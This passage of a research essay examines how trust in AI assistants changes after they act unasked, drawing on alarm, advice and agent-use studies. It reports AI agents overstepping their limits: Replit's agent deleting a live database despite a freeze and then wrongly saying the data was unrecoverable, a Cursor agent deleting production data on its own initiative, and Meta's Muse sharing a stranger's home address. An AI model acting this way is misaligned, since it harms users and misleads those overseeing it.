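The lost client call differs from a wrong forecast in four ways. The manager never chose to take the risk, and the harm happened before she could react. If the assistant had done nothing, she would have had two appointments close together on Thursday, which she might have managed. The assistant may have misjudged what she wanted as well as when the client was free.

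Researchers have studied each of these differences, but mostly with alarms that only warn people, or with unrequested help that went well. So the evidence on whether the differences deepen the loss of trust is indirect, and stronger for some than for others.

### When doing nothing was the alternative

When a forecast is needed, a model's bad forecast replaces one that a person would have made, whereas an unrequested action takes the place of doing nothing. An assistant that decides when to act can intervene when nothing was needed (a false alarm) or do nothing when something was (a miss). Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other, just as a smoke detector sensitive enough to catch every fire will also go off when somebody burns toast.

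Research on alarms distinguishes two responses to such a system. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define compliance as the tendency to do what an alert calls for. They define reliance, more narrowly than usual, as the tendency to take no action as long as there is no alert. If the manager moves a meeting because her assistant has flagged a clash, she is complying. If she stops checking her calendar because the assistant has flagged nothing, she is relying on it.

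Meyer (2001) suggested the distinction between compliance and reliance in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, after an experiment in which students did a simulated production task with a warning indicator. The students partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, but kept responding to invalid ones throughout. If compliance and reliance are independent, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance.

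Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this with 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), a technical report that became a journal article in 2007. Each student used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They pressed a key when the gauge left its safe range, which it did in 40 of the 80 scored trials. One group had no aid, one had a spoken alert that was always right, and two had alerts that were right in 60% of trials. In one of these last two groups, all the alert's errors were false alarms, and in the other, all were misses.

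| | Perfect aid | False alarms only | Misses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts that were correct | 40 of 40 | 40 of 72 | 8 of 8 |
| Silences that were correct | 40 of 40 | 8 of 8 | 40 of 72 |
| Average response time after a correct alert | 0.41 seconds | 1.69 seconds | 0.37 seconds |

The response times show that false alarms reduced compliance and misses did not. Students who had heard many false alarms usually checked the gauge before responding and took about four times as long as those with a perfect aid.

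False alarms also reduced reliance. The researchers told students which kind of error to expect, so the false-alarm group had no reason to look at the gauge while the aid was silent. Yet they tracked the target much less accurately than students with a perfect aid, even in trials with no alert, which suggests they were checking the gauge anyway. Before any alert or failure, their tracking error averaged 243 units, compared with 182 in the group with misses and roughly 100 to 130 in the other two groups.

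The comparison between false alarms and misses is less certain than the effect of false alarms alone. Each group had only seven or eight students, and the difference between 243 and 182 was not statistically significant. Other experiments have found that misses reduce compliance too. Students in the false-alarm group also experienced 32 false alarms, so the experiment can't show how much harm the first one did.

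One explanation that Dixon and colleagues propose is that people notice a false alarm at once but may notice a miss late or never. This applies well to AI assistants. The manager knows about the lost client call, but she probably doesn't know how many useful changes her assistant could have made and didn't. As a result, a cautious assistant will seem better to her than it is, and one that often acts unasked may seem worse.

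However, moving the call may not have been a false alarm. It was one if she could have managed both appointments on Thursday, but if they really clashed, the assistant noticed a real problem and chose a bad solution. An assistant that acts without being asked has to choose the right response as well as correctly detect a problem, whereas an alarm only has to detect the problem.

Suppose the assistant is right 80% of the time that a meeting needs moving, and finds a suitable new slot 95% of the time. If these are independent, its unrequested changes turn out well in 0.80 × 0.95, or 76% of cases. When the manager asks it to move a meeting, she has already decided that the meeting should move, so the change turns out well in 95% of cases. In the earlier example, delegating saved time only when the success rate was above about 92%. By that threshold, she would be right to let this assistant reschedule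 meetings on request but not unasked, even though it is equally good at finding slots in both cases.

### When the user had no chance to refuse

People can resist help simply because they didn't ask for it. One explanation is reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that someone has restricted or threatened. In *Reactance to Recommendations*, Fitzsimons and Lehmann (2004) tested whether expert advice can provoke it. In their first experiment, 130 students read about four possible granola bars, two of which were clearly better than the others. They then read a recommendation for or against one of the bars, from either a health magazine or a shopper who had taken part in a taste test.

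When the magazine recommended one of the two best bars, 71% of students chose it, compared with 93% when the magazine recommended against it. The shopper's advice made no significant difference. In a second experiment, the backlash depended on having a real choice. After an expert advised against the bar, 95% of students chose it if they might receive the bar they picked, compared with 44% if they might receive one at random.

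Nobody had asked for advice in these experiments, so they don't show whether asking would have prevented the backlash. *The contextual effects of advice solicitation on advice outcomes*, a study of advice between people, reports that people rated unsolicited advice as less useful and were less likely to follow it than advice they had asked for, though this depended on whether they wanted advice.

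Harari and Amir (2025) made the same comparison for AI in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*. In their first study, 761 full-time workers in the US imagined preparing a client presentation. The helper was ChatGPT or a colleague, and either volunteered or was asked. Participants then rated how much the helper threatened their sense of competence and how likely they were to use such help in future.

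| Helper | Threat, help requested | Threat, help unrequested | Future use, help requested | Future use, help unrequested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 1.83 | 2.83 | 80.5 | 72.5 |
| ChatGPT | 2.37 | 2.70 | 66.1 | 57.2 |

Helping unasked lowered likely future use by about 8 points for the colleague and 9 for ChatGPT. It raised the sense of threat more for the colleague, because people found ChatGPT's help somewhat threatening even when they had asked for it. People were less inclined to use ChatGPT than the colleague whether or not they had asked for help, which is aversion in the broad sense, but they didn't penalise it noticeably more for helping unasked. This suggests that the manager would also be annoyed if a human secretary rearranged her calendar without being asked.

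*When AI-Based Agents Are Proactive* (Diebel, Goutier and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people imagined writing code for a new feature with an AI assistant. It reports that unrequested help made people feel less competent and therefore less satisfied with the system, and that the loss was greater among those who knew more about AI. A related experiment, *Proactive and Reactive Help from Intelligent Agents in Identity-Relevant Tasks* (Goutier, Diebel and colleagues, 2024), found that people were less willing to accept unrequested help because it threatened their self-image, especially in tasks that mattered to their identity.

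The manager may take pride in how she treats clients but care little about her skill at arranging a calendar. If so, she would mind an unrequested change to a client call more than one to an internal meeting, even if neither caused any trouble.

These experiments show fairly consistently that people are less willing to accept help they didn't ask for. The help never failed, so the experiments don't show whether people lose more trust when unrequested help fails. Someone who already disliked the assistant's initiative might see a failure as confirmation and lose a lot of trust, or might have expected little from its unrequested changes and so have less trust to lose. An experiment could test this by having the same action fail both for people who requested it and for people who didn't.

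### When the harm is already done

An offer of help does no harm if the assistant waits for an answer, but people may object to it at least as much as to unrequested action. Harari and Amir tested this in a second study, with 571 workers and an AI add-on for presentation software. Average likely future use was 58.7 when people had asked the AI for help, 51.5 when it offered help and waited, and 55.6 when it produced a draft presentation without asking.

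People therefore minded the finished draft no more than the offer. With about 190 people in each group, even the 3-point gap between the unrequested draft and requested help could easily be due to chance. The study shows that acting first isn't always worse than asking first. But an unwanted draft is easy to delete, so the study provides little evidence about actions that reach a client before the user sees them.

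Suggestions can also put people off without failing. In *Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), 65 students wrote code with an ordinary chat assistant and with one of three versions that also made suggestions unasked. Students completed 12% to 18% more of the work with these versions. Of those who used the two less intrusive versions, 80% and 90% preferred them to the ordinary assistant. The third version waited 5 seconds between suggestions instead of 20 and showed five at a time instead of three. Only 47% of its users preferred it, even though it raised output by 12%.

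The researchers had also removed some of the third version's guiding instructions, so frequency may not be the only cause. Still, the result shows that an assistant can save people time and yet annoy them so much that they would rather it waited to be asked. Users may therefore turn off unrequested suggestions even when the suggestions are good.

In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025) studied an assistant that could both comment on code and edit it. Eighteen programmers used three versions, one that mostly waited for instructions and two that also acted unasked. The researchers recorded 398 unrequested messages and edits. Programmers used 53% of them and ignored or failed to notice 35%. The researchers classed the other 12% as disruptions, meaning that the programmer was drawn away from their work and then dismissed or reversed what the assistant had done.

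Programmers rated how disruptive each version of the assistant was on a seven-point scale. The version that waited for instructions scored 1.6, the one that acted unasked but showed its position in the code with a cursor scored 3.8, and the one that acted unasked with no visible sign of what it was doing scored 4.6. Half of the programmers still came to leave much of the coding to the assistant and acted as reviewers. Occasional unwanted edits evidently didn't stop them from delegating within a session, probably because they could see and reverse most of the edits immediately.

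Some of an AI agent's actions, such as sending an email, are hard to undo. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) gave 20 computer science students five tasks to do with OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. The tasks were finding a payment deadline, emailing a professor, comparing internship offers, planning a schedule and checking that an assignment was ready to submit. After each task, students rated the agent on several five-point scales.

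Trust fell most sharply on the email task, to an average of 3.10, and this was also where people most wanted the agent to ask before acting, at 4.65. The assignment check had higher stakes but didn't produce the same reaction. The researchers suggest that people were reacting to the combination of an irreversible action and an outsider who would see it, rather than to the stakes alone. Moving a client call is also irreversible and visible to an outsider.

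This is the most direct evidence that people lose more trust when they can't undo the harm, but it comes from a single task. Writing to a professor is also awkward in ways that planning a schedule isn't. A more convincing test would have the agent send the same email with and without a delay during which students could recall it.

Users may also discover harm too late to limit it. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, showed 73 experienced users descriptions of ways agents can depart from what people expect. The users thought the failures they rated most severe were also the hardest to notice. The manager's assistant didn't tell her about the move in time, so both the bad slot and the failure to tell her count against it.

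### When the assistant misjudged what the user wanted

The user defines a forecasting model's task, so the model can be wrong about the future but not about the task. An assistant that acts unasked has to guess what the user wants, and it can guess wrong even if it carries out the action perfectly. In the experiment by Pu and colleagues, the assistant treated some comments in the code as requests for help. One programmer said such comments were just personal notes. Another told the assistant they would write a line themselves, but it wrote the line anyway.

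Pochampally and colleagues distinguish dissatisfaction with an agent's error from "delegation regret", which is dissatisfaction with an agent that goes beyond what the user would have authorised. Delegation regret appeared consistently when the agent acted without first showing students what it was about to do, even when they rated the result as successful. Students often tolerated imperfect output but not unauthorised actions that were irreversible or visible to others.

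The researchers compare this to earlier findings that cockpit automation confused pilots when it did something correct but unexpected. They also relate it to the difference between ability and integrity, two of the qualities people base trust on. An agent that writes a good email and sends it without permission shows ability but seems to lack integrity. Experiments with robots found that apologies and promises did little to restore trust in a robot's ability or integrity after repeated mistakes.

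People may also judge an assistant by a different standard when it acts on its own initiative. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, cite research showing that people who see AI as an agent rather than a tool are more averse to being betrayed by it and hold it to higher standards of trust. An assistant that rearranges a calendar unasked probably seems more like an agent than one that waits for instructions. If so, the lost call may make the manager feel let down in a way that a bad forecast wouldn't, though no experiment described here has tested this.

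In one respect, a mistake about what the user wanted should be easier to forgive than a lack of skill, because the user can correct it with an instruction. The manager's trust should recover faster if she thinks the assistant lacked an instruction than if she thinks it ignored what any sensible secretary would know.

There is reasonable evidence that overstepping bothers people independently of any error, but very little evidence about what they delegate afterwards. Ratings taken just after a task may exaggerate the effect, since people annoyed by an email may use the same agent again the next morning. Mittal and colleagues asked users how various failures would affect their willingness to keep delegating, but people's predictions after reading a scenario can differ from what they do after losing a client call.

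### Four ways to respond

The manager can respond to the lost call in four ways:

- **Carry on.** She leaves the assistant's permissions as they are.
- **Withdraw permission to act unasked.** The assistant still moves meetings when she tells it to, but otherwise leaves the calendar alone.
- **Withdraw that type of task.** She takes back the whole calendar but still has the assistant draft her letters.
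- **Drop the assistant.** She stops using it for anything.

None of the studies described here measures these four responses separately, so what follows is inference.

Which response makes sense depends on what the manager concludes from the failure. Suppose that in a typical month the assistant makes 10 unrequested changes to her calendar, reschedules 40 meetings on request and drafts 60 letters. As before, a good change saves her 5 minutes and a bad one loses her 60. If 76% of unrequested changes turn out well, they lose her an average of 10.6 minutes each. If 95% of requested changes turn out well, they save her an average of 1.75 minutes each. Suppose also that each letter saves her 3 minutes, after subtracting the time she spends checking it.

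| Response | Unrequested changes | Requested changes | Letters | Total saved per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | −106 minutes | 70 minutes | 180 minutes | 144 minutes |
| Withdraw permission to act unasked | – | 70 minutes | 180 minutes | 250 minutes |
| Withdraw the calendar | – | – | 180 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Drop the assistant | – | – | – | 0 minutes |

With these figures, her best choice is to withdraw only the assistant's permission to act unasked. Carrying on as before is worse than taking back the whole calendar, because the unrequested changes waste more time than the requested ones save. Dropping the assistant is the worst choice, since she would give up three hours' help with letters because of a problem with meetings.

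The best response changes if the lost call also makes her doubt how well the assistant carries out her requests. If she now expects only 90% of requested changes to turn out well, each one loses her 1.5 minutes on average. Withdrawing only the permission to act unasked would then save 120 minutes a month, and taking back the whole calendar would save 180. Dropping the assistant would be justified only if she also came to believe that its letters take more time than they save. One badly timed call is weak evidence of that, unless she thinks the same carelessness affects everything it does.

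People's stated preferences fit a partial withdrawal. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 US adults about handing everyday and work activities to AI agents. Willingness to delegate depended heavily on the task, and respondents distinguished between how much of a task the AI should carry out and who should have authority over it. In written answers, they tended to favour letting AI do much of the work while people kept oversight, approval or the final decision. They were describing general preferences rather than reacting to a failure, but they clearly saw options between full autonomy and none.

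The students who used OpenClaw also judged it task by task. They wanted it to ask before sending email but were happy to give it wide freedom to find files and plan schedules. This suggests distrust of one kind of action need not extend to the whole assistant. But Biswas and colleagues found that confidence partly carries over between tasks, so the manager might well check her next few letters more carefully.

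In the research on alarms, students who had heard many false alarms kept looking at the gauge when they had no need to, and their other work suffered. The manager might likewise leave every permission in place but start reading through her calendar each evening in case the assistant has changed something. Her permissions alone would not show that she had stopped taking the assistant's silence to mean that nothing had changed. If she spent 10 minutes checking on each of 20 working days, it would take her 200 minutes a month, more than the 144 the assistant saves her.

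The stricter her response, the harder it is for her to discover that she has been too strict, which is another example of the hot stove effect. If she withdraws only the permission to act unasked, she can still see how well the assistant finds new slots, but not whether it has become better at judging when a meeting needs to move. If she takes back the whole calendar, she can judge the assistant only by its letters, which are weak evidence of how well it schedules.

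## What users of AI agents do after failures

Laboratory experiments can record a person's next decision after an error, but they seldom last longer than one session. Companies that run AI agents have months of usage records, and a few users have publicly described what they did after an agent caused serious damage. Both sources suggest that people often keep delegating, but people who quit drop out of the records, and the public accounts come from unusual users.

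### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use Claude Code, the company's agent for writing and running software. By default, users had to approve each action, but they could let the agent work without manual approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

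Interruptions also became more common with experience. People with around 10 sessions of experience stopped the agent in 5% of turns, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working to when it stops. More experienced users did so in around 9%. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each step beforehand and so rarely need to step in, while experienced users let the agent run and intervene when something goes wrong. The manager would make the same change if she stopped approving each calendar edit but still watched the calendar.

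Users sometimes interrupt an agent that hasn't failed. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and in 17% they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 14%, they had enough help to continue alone or wanted to take the next step themselves.

Automatic approval does not always mean trust, either. Anthropic notes that some users may have been changing a default they disliked, and that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission, which suggests that approval can become a habit. Someone who approves almost everything gives up little control by turning the requests off. The company has since made a more autonomous mode the default on several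 plans, so a user's settings may now reveal even less about trust.

### People who quit disappear from the figures

Anyone with 750 sessions has probably seen the agent make mistakes, but the experienced group includes only people who kept using it. The rise in automatic approval therefore doesn't show that trust generally survives failures.

Suppose 1,000 people start using an agent, of whom 200 always approve its actions automatically and 800 never do. Nobody changes this habit, but many people stop using the agent. If 150 of the first group and 225 of the second are still using it after 750 sessions, the rate of automatic approval has risen from 20% to 40% (150/375), assuming everyone uses the agent equally often. The rate would still be 40% if all 50 automatic approvers who left did so after a disastrous failure.

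Some users leave for good. SaaStr, a community for people in business software, reports a 2026 conversation between its founder, Jason Lemkin, and Amjad Masad, chief executive of the coding platform Replit. Masad said that marketing that promised an app from a single prompt had lost the industry a huge number of customers, who "hit reality, gave up, and never came back". He also warned against judging today's tools by a bad experience six months ago. Masad has a product to sell, but the hot stove effect also predicts that people will leave and never try again.

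To measure the effect of a failure, a researcher would have to follow users from before it happened, count those who stop using the agent, and compare them with similar users who had no failure over the same period. Anthropic's averages by length of experience do not include that comparison.

### Three deleted databases

Some individual cases document what a user did after an agent failed. In July 2025, Lemkin was building an app on Replit by describing what he wanted in plain language. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's agent wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, even though Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes. By SaaStr's own account, he had warned it eleven times in capital letters. The agent then wrongly told him that the data could not be recovered.

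On 18 July, Lemkin posted "I will never trust Replit again", according to NDTV. Masad apologised and promised a refund, and Replit began separating test databases from live ones so that its agent could not repeat the deletion. Eight days later, SFist (2025) reported that Lemkin was still using Replit, after what he called "mega improvements".

In its account of the deletion, SaaStr recommends using such tools only for prototypes and less important applications until they mature. But SaaStr says that by May 2026 it had three human staff and more than 20 agents, including one built on Replit that sends marketing campaigns by itself. Lemkin advises other companies to review every output for the first 30 days, which amounts to requiring approval at first and relaxing it as the agent's record improves.

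Alexey Grigorev, who runs free online data engineering courses, was stricter. He describes his case in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published in his newsletter, alexeyondata. In February 2026, he was using Claude Code to run Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure according to a file listing what exists. He had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform began creating duplicates of everything. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates. While it was doing so, he copied the old file over, and the agent started using it without his noticing. The agent then proposed having Terraform delete everything listed in the file, which now included the live course platform, and Grigorev let it go ahead.

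The command destroyed two and a half years of coursework along with the automatic backups. Amazon, which hosted the platform, restored the data about 24 hours later from a copy that Grigorev couldn't see.

Afterwards, he barred agents from running any Terraform commands. He now reviews every plan and carries out deletions himself, and he has added backups that Terraform cannot delete, which would limit the damage from another failure. He kept using the agent for other work. In the same post, written less than two weeks after the deletion, he says Claude Code had helped him update teaching materials, with "quite a bit of guidance".

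Grigorev had agreed to the deletion, so it was only partly unrequested. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he blames himself rather than the agent and says he doesn't want "to go back to the old way" of working. Someone who blames how they used an agent has reason to keep it and change their procedures.

In the third case, nobody had approved the damaging step. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports on PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, said that a Cursor coding agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when its login details failed to match. He said the agent acted "entirely on its own initiative" when it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It erased the live database and its backups in about nine seconds.

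The disruption lasted 30 hours. Railway, the company that stored the data, restored it within half an hour after its chief executive stepped in. It also changed its system so that such deletions no longer happen immediately. Three days after publicising the failure, Crane told ABC News that he would still use AI every day "for everything we're doing". He also called for destructive actions to require a confirmation that an agent cannot supply by itself. His comment about using AI was about AI in general and stated only an intention, so it is weaker evidence than Lemkin's record over the following year.

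All three users kept delegating to AI, but each changed the arrangement. Replit separated its databases, Grigorev took back one type of task, and Railway delayed deletions. Because these changes reduced the danger, forgiveness alone doesn't explain why they kept delegating.

Personal assistants have caused smaller accidents, more like the lost client call. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) describes how Meta's agent Muse gave a buyer the home address of a man selling something online, and arranged a pickup without his knowledge. TechRadar's *'You gotta never do that again'* takes its title from his reaction. He spoke as if correcting an assistant, but the quote doesn't show what he let it do afterwards.

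In November 2026, an investor named Matt Smith received 72 eggs that his AI agent had ordered, even though they weren't on the shopping list he had given it. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* that the agent first suggested it had misread the list, then said it had no reason for adding them. Smith therefore had no reason to think the cause had been fixed. Landymore doesn't report whether Smith still lets the agent shop.

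### Whose failures become public

People hear about failures like these only if somebody publicises them. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days. A user who deletes an assistant after a missed appointment has little reason to write about it, and journalists have little reason to cover it.

Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane all run technology businesses and have professional reasons to keep using AI. Lemkin's later enthusiasm is also weaker evidence because he has a commercial tie to Replit, which SaaStr's sponsor page lists as a Diamond sponsor of its 2026 conference.

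All three also got their data back. Two of them had help from a chief executive, which an ordinary customer is unlikely to get. They might have reacted differently if they had lost the data for good.

These cases probably also overrepresent spectacular damage relative to minor annoyances, so the failures may be worse than most users ever see. The cases show that a person can resume delegating soon after a severe failure, even one caused by an action nobody requested, but they can't be used to estimate how many people do.

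### How trust can fall while use rises

Lemkin wrote that he would never trust Replit again, but he was using it eight days later. A survey about trust that week might have counted him as a user who distrusted the product. Whole populations can also report distrust of a product while continuing to use it.

Use of coding agents is growing. In a report on expertise in using Claude Code, Anthropic states that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub that show activity by coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Neither figure measures how much people trust the agents' output.

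A person can lose trust in an AI assistant's accuracy and still have more reason to use it. Suppose a programmer gives an assistant tasks that would take 20 minutes by hand, expects it to succeed 90% of the time, and spends 5 minutes checking each result. If checking catches every mistake and a failed attempt saves nothing, the assistant saves an average of 0.9 × 20 − 5, or 13 minutes per task. A year later, the programmer has seen more errors and expects success only 80% of the time, but the assistant can now attempt tasks that would take an hour by hand, with 15 minutes of checking. It now saves an average of 0.8 × 60 − 15, or 33 minutes per task, more than double the earlier figure.

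Average trust can also fall without anyone changing their mind. If 100 early users rate their trust at 7 out of 10, and 100 new users who are more cautious rate theirs at 4, the average drops to 5.5 while the number of users doubles. A survey would have to question the same people each year to rule this out.

Employers and default settings can also increase use, whatever people think of the results. A user who has learned which tasks an agent does badly may report less trust overall but delegate the remaining tasks more freely. Grigorev banned Terraform commands but kept using Claude Code, which would be hard to express as a single trust score. People may therefore not be delegating less even when surveys find that trust is falling, and they may still remember failures even as use grows.

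### Drivers who ignored a recommendation

Some workers receive algorithmic recommendations all day, and company records of each decision provide a different kind of field evidence. In *Algorithm Aversion: Evidence from Ridesharing Drivers*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied a large Asian ride-hailing platform that had begun to recommend where drivers should go next. They combined records of individual tasks with driver surveys.

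Drivers were less likely to follow a recommendation that conflicted with their own past experience of the same place at the same time. For example, a driver who remembers waiting an hour for a fare outside a stadium on weekday afternoons might ignore advice to go there on a Tuesday afternoon but follow the same algorithm's advice to go to the airport. This distrust depended on the situation, so it was a narrower reaction than abandoning the algorithm.

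Drivers were also less inclined to follow a recommendation when their peers were doing something else, especially when uncertain. More experienced drivers and those who had got good results from the algorithm copied their peers less and used the recommendations more.

Drivers may have been right to ignore the recommendations. The platform designed the algorithm to make the whole system more efficient, and Liu and colleagues note that this can conflict with individual drivers' interests. Sending some cars to a quiet district may shorten passengers' waits but cost those drivers money. An assistant that works only for the manager doesn't create that conflict, so she has one less reason to overrule it.

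### A quiz with AI teammates

A quiz competition more closely resembles the choice between using an assistant only for advice and letting it act. For *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two tournaments in which 23 experienced quiz players formed nine teams and chose AI teammates from a pool of 16. The players saw only the systems' nicknames and had to learn from play which were good.

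Each game had two kinds of question. On "tossups", any human or AI player could buzz in and answer without consulting the team. A correct answer earned 10 points, while a wrong one usually lost the team 5 and barred it from that question. On "bonuses", the humans agreed on an answer, saw two AI teammates' answers, explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer.

Teams could mute an AI teammate, which stopped it from buzzing for the rest of the game, but they still saw its suggestions on the bonuses. Muting therefore resembles barring an assistant from acting unasked while still getting its advice.

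In one game, an AI buzzed after hearing about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat. It answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence, but the correct answer was Christ. Its team immediately asked to mute it for the rest of the game. After this one absurd answer, the AI could still advise the team but could no longer act on its own.

Across all games, recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of muting, and teams muted more on topics where the AIs were weak, such as music. Muting was generally a sensible response to poor performance, since eight of the nine teams earned more points by muting their AI teammates than they would have by leaving them active. The ninth, a strong team, muted too readily.

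The timing was much less accurate. Gor and colleagues compared each decision with the best possible one, worked out afterwards with full knowledge of the questions and the AIs' answers. Only 9% of mutes came at the best moment, while 73% came too late and 18% came too early. The early mutes were early by an average of 9.8 questions, about half a game. They also report that mutes overall came an average of 3.4 questions too early, but the other figures allow an average of no more than about 1.8. The more secure finding is that teams usually muted a weak AI too late but occasionally muted a useful one far too early.

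On the bonuses, where the humans could inspect each answer before using it, the teams relied on AI heavily and well.

| Source of the answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Human team before seeing the AI answers | 42.8% |
| One of the two AI teammates, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better AI answer, picked with hindsight | 77.6% |
| Human team after seeing both AI answers | 81.7% |

When teams were wrong at first and the AI was right, they failed to adopt its answer 3.9% of the time. They were misled into a wrong answer on 1.7% of the questions they had right at first. Both rates are low, and neither suggests a general aversion to AI.

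Although the averages don't show it, teams failed to switch 64.5% of the time when one AI agreed with their wrong answer and the other was right. Players seem to have treated the agreement as confirmation. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, they misled initially correct teams more than 10% of the time.

Teams also improved with practice. When their AI teammates disagreed, the teams picked the correct answer 27% of the time in early rounds and 75% in later ones. They could keep learning because a muted teammate still offered answers on the bonus questions, though the hot stove effect applied to its buzzing.

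The competition is a limited guide to office work because the players were experts, each session lasted about two hours, and the question writers targeted the AIs' weaknesses. Players could not mute human teammates, so the results can't show whether they would have been more patient with a person who gave the same absurd answer.

The rules also didn't let teams turn an AI off for music questions while leaving it on for military history. Gor and colleagues recommend controls that vary by topic and difficulty. With such controls, the manager could stop her assistant from moving client calls without being asked and still let it rearrange internal meetings.
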